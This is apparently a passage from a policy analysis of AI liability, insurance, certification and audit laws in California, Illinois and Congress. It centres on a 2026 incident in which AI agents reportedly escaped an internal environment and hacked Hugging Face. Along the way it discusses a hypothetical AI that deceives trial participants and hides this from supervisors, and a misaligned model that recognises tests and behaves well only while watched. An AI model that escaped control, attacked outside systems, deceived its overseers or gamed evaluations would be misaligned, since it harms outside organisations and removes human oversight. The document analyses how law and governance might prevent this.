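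Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness. If a copy of the overnight agent wrecks a hospital's computers, and the hospital proves that the company skipped a safety test, the hospital must still show that the test would have led the company to prevent the escape. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace why a model acted as it did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it. In one well-known case, a federal appeals court let juries infer causation when a careless act makes a type of accident more likely and that accident happens. He would also let a jury infer carelessness whenever a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, which would give the hospital a fairly strong case.

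Economists like liability because it makes companies pay for risks they would otherwise impose on everyone else. A government can tax carbon dioxide, since each ton does about the same harm, but it can't tax a training run by the risk it adds, because nobody knows how much that is. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that harm from AI will be easier to trace to one company after it happens. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, while negligence law only requires them to adopt established ones.

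### What the July victims could claim

Negligence law covers models that a company uses internally, while products liability, the law on defective goods, generally applies only to harm from things that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the hacking in July 2026, so Hugging Face would probably have to base an ordinary damages claim on negligence.

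Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical case very like this one, in which a model keeps getting into an online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend a lot of money working out what happened and improving security. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, currently gives the owner no remedy. Courts would have to recognize a new duty, perhaps modelled on the federal law against hacking.

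Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on September 29, 2026, relying on California's hacking law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST is suing on its own behalf under the state's Unfair Competition Law because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorized access.

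Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access. A California law in force since January 2026 bars OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously, but that doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind. The May sightings of agents on the internet may help its case, while OpenAI's failure to notice the attack on Hugging Face until July 20 hurts it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the court has apparently not ruled yet.

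The California Attorney General's November suit also relies on unfair competition law. Both suits could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but neither would establish that a company hacked by someone else's AI can recover its costs.

### Unsettled law

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers across the United States. State courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In a case against Character Technologies, a federal trial judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product, but the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Most early suits allege that chatbots encouraged suicide or violence, and legislators have mainly had such harms in mind.

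In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would expand AI developers' liability by letting people sue them under a new federal claim based on products liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would limit it by protecting developers from some suits over errors their products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill fits the overnight agent well, since its developer was using it internally and no professional was relying on its advice.

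### When the harm is larger than the company

Even victims with a perfect claim can recover no more than the defendant can pay. In an illustration with invented numbers, a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its developer is worth $100 billion, and victims who sued would win half the time. The developer could halve the risk for $200 million.

The precaution is well worth its price to society because it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 2,000, which prevents $500 million in expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its own value of $100 billion, and it has only a 1 in 2 chance of losing that after a disaster. Its expected saving is therefore 1/2,000 × 1/2 × $100 billion, or $25 million, which is less than the precaution's price, so a company that cares only about money declines. Even if it were certain to lose its whole value after a disaster, it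 would save only $50 million and still decline.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In general, a company will pay for a precaution up to:

reduction in risk × chance that a suit succeeds × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

Society should be willing to pay up to the reduction in risk multiplied by the total harm. In the illustration, the developer counts only 5% of the benefit to society, though other assumptions give different results.

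| Change to the illustration | Saving to society | Saving to the developer | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $25 million | No |
| Suit certain to succeed | $500 million | $50 million | No |
| Developer worth $900 billion | $500 million | $225 million | Yes |
| Chance of disaster is 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Precaution costs $20 million | $500 million | $25 million | Yes |
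| Harm of $50 billion, chance of 1 in 100, suit certain to succeed | $250 million | $250 million | Yes |

Liability can work well for harm that a company could pay for. It may also be enough for much larger harm if the harm is fairly likely or the precaution is cheap. But with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, the developer would still refuse any precaution costing more than $250 million, while society should be willing to spend up to $5 billion. And if the developer believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will act on that estimate whatever the true figure is.

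Ramakrishnan argues that negligence deters harm on this scale better than strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the more profitable way would cause $5 trillion in damage instead of $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the less damaging release. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the company if it had been careful.

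That helps, but what the company can lose still limits what it will spend. In the first illustration, complete protection from lawsuits would be worth only $50 million to the developer, a quarter of the cost of the precaution. One of Ramakrishnan's examples has the same problem. A company worth $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety programme would cut the chance to 1%, and a $200 million programme would cut it to 0.1%. With no programme, the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, half the cost of the more effective one. The company might pay for a cheaper programme if that would satisfy a jury, but financial self-interest alone wouldn't lead it to choose the $200 million one.

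Real companies also care about their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the payments do. The people making the decisions also have their own money and careers to lose. In a separate case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they hadn't employed independent investigators. No executive could pay $1 trillion either, but the fear of personal ruin might influence executives more than the company's expected loss does.

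The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless. A developer that has already caused enormous harm may have years before a court makes it pay. Ramakrishnan points out that it might use that time to gamble on building a more powerful system, since it would have little left to lose if that went wrong too.

### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages after a big enough catastrophe. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse. Courts add punitive damages to the victim's compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness.

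In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive another $20 million in punitive damages. If developers expected such awards, they would have to account for the larger risk while they could still pay for it.

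Weil acknowledges that plaintiffs could rarely prove malice or recklessness, and that judges dislike punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In his example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. Legislators could drop the need to prove malice, but they can't override the constitutional right to due process, which is one reason judges are reluctant to allow such large awards.

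Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. A jury that put the chance at 0.02% would award $200 million, while one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by at least that much. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a fair reply to people who want detailed regulation, but it is less persuasive to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject any policy based on such estimates.

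The plan also needs enough near misses. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the most that insurance could pay if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that amount if there are 10. In the $1 trillion illustration, the developer can pay at most $100 billion and loses half the suits, so each near miss costs it at most $50 billion on average. Charging it for the whole risk would take at least 20 near misses per catastrophe.

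A misaligned system that waited for a good opportunity might produce no near misses at all. Weil also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That rule makes sense, but it would require the jury to answer another hard technical question.

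The Hugging Face attack seems close to what Weil has in mind, since the agents did limited damage but showed that they could attack an outside company without being told to. But punitive damages can only be added to an ordinary claim, so Hugging Face couldn't recover them if tort law doesn't recognize its costs as a loss.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models gain dangerous abilities. Developers would then pay for the risk when they deploy a model, before anyone is hurt. Insurers would want evidence of safety before covering a model, and they have less reason than the developer to be optimistic. A developer that couldn't find affordable cover, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the model.

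That makes an insurer's approval close to a licence. Weil admits that the scheme is partly regulation in advance. Some light-touch advocates may dislike it for that reason, although private insurers would make the decisions instead of officials. A legislature would also have to decide what counts as deployment. If deployment meant only release to the public, the company could have run the overnight agent without insurance.

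Insurance puts more money at stake, but only up to the policy's limit. In the illustration, if payment after a disaster were certain, the developer would need $300 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion before the precaution paid for itself. The insurer would also have to notice the precaution and lower the premium. Weil says regulators and insurers would need better ways of evaluating models to set requirements and prices. This is a serious problem for loss of control, because a misaligned model that recognizes tests could behave well during them and earn its developer a low premium.

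The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and, in return, caps their liability. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors suggested in 2024 that this arrangement might be a good model for AI. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe without relying on liability, but nobody knows which rules would make a very capable AI system safe, so he wants its developer to bear the whole risk.

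### Could liability be the main tool?

Weil's best argument for putting liability first is that companies know more than officials about which precautions work. He also thinks liability would discourage innovation only when the expected harm came close to the benefits. He wants legislators to settle the rules early, since companies respond to the damages they expect and judges may take too long to clarify the law.

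Leicht writes in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that Ball, a light-touch advocate, "rejects the casino" of lawsuits, which seem to punish companies almost at random. A developer that can't tell what a jury will consider careful may spend its money on lawyers instead of safety, or keep a useful model off the market.

Ramakrishnan raises a related objection, that strict liability might lead developers to withhold models that do more good than harm. A model that finds software flaws may help thousands of defenders and a few criminals, but its developer would pay for all the crimes and collect only part of the value to the defenders. Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits separately. The objection mostly concerns misuse of released models. Making a company pay when its internal agent escapes wouldn't deprive the public of a product, though it might slow research.

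Leicht also doubts that lawsuits can restrain the companies that matter most. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he argues that developers who believe they are about to transform the world won't care much about a drawn-out suit afterwards. A company expecting vast profits arguably has more to lose, and the richer developer in the table does take the precaution, but liability won't deter a company whose leaders think a court judgment will hardly matter by then.

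Lawsuits can't address some risks. Weil notes that if one company's progress pushes a rival to rush out a dangerous system, the victims can't realistically sue the first company. A foreign developer may have no assets that an American court can seize.

Liability can also work against the other light-touch tools. A developer that studies a danger carefully creates documents that plaintiffs can use to show it knew about the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks when society depends on them to do both. SB 53's summaries of internal risk already give companies a similar reason to test less.

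Legislators could try to reverse the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to look for harm and disclose it, don't employ outside investigators, or omit a precaution a comparable developer uses. He doubts this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

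## Developers who decline certification or break their own promises

A developer that fears lawsuits may also accept inspection in return for protection from them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, designs a certification system around that exchange. He was then a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored California's certification bill.

### Inspection in return for protection

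Under Ball's proposal, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses several private certifiers, each with its own standards for safety and security. To get a certificate, a developer chooses a certifier, meets its standards and undergoes an audit every year. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw it if the developer stops complying. A developer that doesn't join can still be sued as usual.

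Ball took the idea of competing private regulators largely from Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but made it voluntary. He wants certification to compete with ordinary liability, so that developers' choices test which system is better. But those choices would only show which system developers prefer, and the public might be safer under the other one.

Ball justifies the protection by comparing AI to other technologies that everything else depends on. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, though a power company has to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire. He also worries that plaintiffs will sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese start-up built an agent called Manus partly on Anthropic's models, and he thinks anyone harmed by Manus would have found Anthropic by far the easiest company to sue, however little Anthropic was to blame.

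In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage found much of the proposal appealing and thought it deserved serious consideration, but his exchange of comments with Ball reached no conclusion.

### When the model itself causes the harm

An escaped model is more like the faulty power line than the telephone fraud, and Ball treats it that way. His proposal leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of their models, and his example is a model used internally that gets out of its secure environment and harms outsiders. The company that ran the overnight agent could therefore hold a certificate and still be sued by anyone the copies harmed.

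Certification therefore wouldn't weaken whatever deterrence liability already provides against loss of control. But the reward for joining is protection from misuse suits, which has nothing to do with that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects misuse suits to cost it $40 million a year and certification costs $25 million a year, so it joins. The certifier then requires better containment of internal agents, which costs another $20 million a year. Certification now costs $45 million a year, so the developer leaves, unless the containment would also save it more than $5 million a year in other ways. The certifier can demand safeguards against loss of control only as long as protection from misuse suits is worth more than the total cost. A company that uses its models only internally has no customers to misuse them, so the protection is worth nothing to it.

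The one indirect link is that if the certifier's standards cover containment, a developer that breaks them could also lose its protection against misuse suits. Ball wants oversight of whole companies, including the models they use internally, and he lists work on alignment and control among the safeguards that governance should encourage. But he leaves the standards to the certifiers.

Ball also sketches weaker versions of the bargain. Full protection might apply only to incidents with less than perhaps $500 million in property damage. Or, for every kind of tort claim, a certified developer might be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the victim could try to rebut that presumption. This second version would help a developer whose model had escaped. He expects some companies would decline it because the protection is weaker.

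### Who would decline

Companies that don't expect to lose in court have little reason to join. Ball himself points out that most tort cases are dismissed or settled and very few reach trial. A developer might reasonably conclude that it can afford to settle the occasional claim.

A company that is behind its rivals might decline certification because it takes time. Ball argues against relying on liability partly because "every month matters" in the competition with China, and a trailing company could make the same argument against certification. The delay might be small, since certifiers would audit the company once a year instead of approving each model. But a standard that required weeks of testing before internal use would still delay the company by weeks.

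Foreign developers such as Manus may have little to fear from American courts. If victims would sue Anthropic anyway, Manus gains almost nothing from protection against American lawsuits.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may badly want the protection but be unable to qualify for it. It usually can't monitor what people do with the model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Ball thinks any liability system would come close to strict liability for such developers, since a plaintiff could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer. He suggests that open models could have their own certifiers and standards. That might persuade their developers to join, but it wouldn't give them control over downloaded copies.

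The bargain would therefore appeal most to established American companies that sell access to their models and have a lot of money to lose.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was at first close to Ball's idea. In an early version recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would have needed a plan to address several dangers, including "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration", which covers the overnight agent fairly well. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill's summary doesn't limit this presumption to misuse, so it might have protected a developer whose model had escaped, which Ball's main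 proposal wouldn't do.

Legislators removed both provisions. Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. Many courts would probably have allowed this evidence anyway, so the final law offers no useful safe harbour.

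The final law also gives certifiers less guidance on what to look for. It defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, this would presumably include SB 53, and therefore the company's own framework. Certifiers must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but the law no longer names autonomy or escape among those risks. The June version, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), also provided for an "advanced safety standard" for systems that did substantially better than the law required, but the final law dropped it.

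AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must set up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

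Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Newsom connected the two laws with "the concerns raised in recent incidents". But neither law would have required OpenAI or Anthropic to commission an audit before the incidents of July. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect in January 2027, but the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a certifier.

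A reasonable explanation for starting this way is that the new laws create the auditing profession that a later audit requirement would need. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures, professional rules and enough resources for such complicated work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interpreted this to mean that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how. SB 53 and several other California bills once included compulsory audits, but none had become law with them by July 2026. The new laws don't yet affect a developer that chooses not to use these auditors.

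### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois requires yearly audits without waiting for the profession to develop. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

The auditor can see all the materials reasonably needed for the work. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance, and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report. The developer has 30 days to publish a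 summary and a redacted version, according to a guide from Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

| | Must developers take part? | Protection from lawsuits | Does it help after an escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's main proposal | No | Full protection for misuse by others | No |
| SB 813, early version | No | Presumption of reasonable care | Possibly |
| SB 813 as signed | No | None, but a court may consider an audit | Only as evidence |
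| Illinois law | Yes, if large | None | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which weakens the claim that the industry couldn't bear audits. A company just over the $500 million threshold might still find them harder to afford. Large developers can't lawfully refuse an audit, but the biggest could easily afford the penalties.

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company keeps its promises, not whether its models are safe. If the company running the overnight agent had promised to monitor its agents constantly, an auditor could discover, perhaps many months later, that the monitoring had stopped. If the company had not promised any monitoring, the auditor might have no deviation to report.

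### Certifiers that compete to be lenient

Developers who can choose their certifier may choose the least demanding one. Ball's main safeguard is the commission's power to revoke a negligent certifier's licence, after which all of that certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Suppose Companies A and B both use a certifier known to be lenient, and B's models cause a major harm that proper oversight would have prevented. If the commission revokes the licence, A loses its protection too. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts careless clients.

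Ball calls this a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt, because a commission might hesitate to punish one developer for what another did, especially if most of the industry used the same certifier. In Ball's example the commission also acts after the harm, which is too late if the harm is an AI escape that nobody can reverse. The certifier risks only its future fees. It would have more to lose if it had to deposit money that the state could keep if the certifier was negligent.

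His other suggestions concern the certifiers' staff, many of whom would probably come from AI companies. Staff might have to sell their shares in those companies. Legislators could bar people who had recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards and limit the proportion of such people on the staff.

California's law offers no protection from lawsuits, so the state can't threaten to withdraw it. The law relies instead on rules about certifiers' independence. A certifier may accept market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The certifier must also be free of the company's control, and the state's procedures for ending a designation must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. These rules address bribery better than they address the hope of repeat business, because an auditor paid the same fee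 whatever it finds may still lose the client next year after an unfavorable report.

Legislators also relaxed AB 1405's limits on auditors joining companies they have audited. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job at the company during the audit, and generally bans relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently apply to the company soon after the audit ends.

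Still, lenient certification is less valuable to developers in California than it would be under Ball's plan, where it would block misuse suits until someone withdrew the certificate. In California, a plaintiff can tell the jury that the audit was superficial, so a developer that wants useful evidence has some reason to choose a strict auditor.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Under SB 53, a large developer that avoids certifiers still has to follow its own framework. Just over a month after the law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating its framework.

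OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this level was supposed to trigger safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, so the dispute concerned the part of OpenAI's plan that mattered most for loss of control.

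OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

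Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one lacked the ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A user can supervise a long task, so this doesn't prove that the model could work alone, but it makes OpenAI's position harder to accept without seeing the tests.

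OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

More generally, a company can write a vague promise and wait until a model is ready for release to decide what it means. Precise promises would be easier to enforce, which gives companies an incentive not to make them. According to Ziosi and co-authors, one choice California still faces in carrying out SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be. An Illinois-style auditor could help by giving an opinion on a vague promise, and on the tests behind it, without relying on what the company chose to publish.

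The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, while investigating the Hugging Face attack, the office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. In its November lawsuit, it accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Because the suit relies on older laws, it may not settle how a court should read an ambiguous framework.

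### The price of a broken promise

A company just over SB 53's revenue threshold takes in $1 million, the law's maximum penalty, in about 17 and a half hours. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that amount within 53 minutes, and it would take in $3 million, Illinois's penalty for a repeated violation, in less than three hours.

If keeping a promise would delay by a month a product that would bring in $2 million a day, the company would lose about $60 million in sales, as much as 60 maximum penalties. Nolan reports that penalties could run into the millions, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. The total would also depend on how a court counts violations, and a company that repeatedly ignored its framework might owe considerably more than one that misread a single clause.

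### Customers, insurers and reputation

Light-touch advocates can reply that they never meant fines to be the main incentive. Ball expects AI companies to earn much of their money by automating office work for corporate customers, some of them in heavily regulated industries. A bank that must answer to its own regulators may insist on a certified supplier. A developer that declined certification would then lose business, so a state-backed certificate could matter far more to it than a standard government fine.

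There is little evidence so far to test this prediction. Large developers seem to care how trustworthy they look. OpenAI publicly defended its compliance within days of the Codex release, and both it and Anthropic backed the Illinois audits. Ramakrishnan's studies of bad publicity after lawsuits also support this view. But a company may also support audits because they burden its smaller rivals, and concern for its reputation didn't lead OpenAI to turn on its usual monitoring before the July tests. Anthropic's return to pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute may have been a response to criticism, but nobody has shown that it was.

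Insurers have stopped companies before. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment found insurance unaffordable or couldn't get it at all. He attributes this to uncertainty about what courts would do, so it doesn't show that insurers can tell a safe company from a dangerous one, which they would have to do to reward good containment. An AI developer can also operate without insurance unless the law requires it.

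Customers judge what a company sells, so a bank can ask for a certificate before it buys a model but may never hear of the internal model that writes its supplier's code. A company that has no customers yet, or gives its models away, has less business to lose. Market pressure is therefore strongest on established sellers, which are the companies most likely to accept certification anyway. Amodei raised a similar objection to the voluntary White House accord.

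## Stronger rules now on offer, and whether they are premature

Others besides Amodei want legal duties to replace voluntary promises. Four proposals for such duties appeared in the second half of 2026: a request from OpenAI to strengthen SB 53, a detailed federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, a draft federal bill from Anthropic, and a bill that would require an AI "kill switch". None appears to have become law. Light-touch advocates' objection that stronger rules are premature fits some parts of these proposals much better than others.

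### Monitoring during training and testing

OpenAI made its request on August 21, a month after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and have security that stops them from getting around internal controls. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that companies should also have to notify any organization whose security their models had breached.

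OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitoring when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so this proposal directly addresses one cause of the July incident. It would help in two of the hard cases, misaligned systems and unreleased models.

But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The overnight agent didn't break into anyone else's system, so its escape probably wouldn't count. The agent was also a finished model doing ordinary work, while the request concerned models in training or evaluation.

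OpenAI asked for these changes when California's legislative session had only days left. On September 9, Lehane endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's signature, and none of them would make the changes.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on July 23. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, based partly on how much they spend on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

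| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework that meets federal minimums; yearly compliance audit; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
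| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or meets the deception test. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition. The company running the overnight agent would have to report the escape within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had lost control. The bill still doesn't define "loss of control", and it wouldn't help if the engineers never noticed the escape.

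The bill also goes further than California on internal use. A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all, while California's requirement covers only "extensive" internal use and doesn't define the term. The quarterly summaries would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review them.

The bill addresses capabilities that appear suddenly mainly through licensed verifiers. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, but a federal verifier would also judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, including for internal use. If a new capability made the verifier's last assessment invalid, the verifier would have seven days to report this. That report would still depend on somebody having tested for the capability.

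A model is "good enough" here if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a hypothetical model offers $100 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass if the verifier put the chance of disaster at 5% but fail at 15%. Expert estimates differ by much more than that, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

A developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then say whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no specific penalty for an inadequate response, although later regulations might. It also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. That may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main punishment for careless ones.

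If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The first order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if the danger was too urgent to give notice. Later orders could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them after making a new finding. This power could stop a model that only its developer uses, which no state law now allows officials to do on these grounds. To use it, however, the Secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

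Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, or $10 million for each day a company disobeyed an emergency order. In the earlier example, the company would lose about $60 million in sales if it kept its promise and delayed for a month, but would face only up to about $30 million in fines if it broke the promise for that month, so it might still choose to pay. Disobeying an emergency order for a month could cost $300 million, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

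The tiers leave a gap because a company that spent billions on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for spending, revenue and computing power, but couldn't lower them even if smaller models became dangerous.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack and was pressing for a committee vote in September. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared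 Committee this Summer*.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

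The draft therefore names loss of control, but it would make a model that poses this risk harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

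Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Ball tried to reduce this danger by proposing that a commission be able to revoke certifiers' licences.

The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its company security provisions and says it has ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Those provisions are directly relevant to models used internally.

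After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other objections. Amodei's November 30 suggestions, which included government authority to block training or releases, went well beyond the October draft but were not a revised bill.

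### The Kill Switch Act

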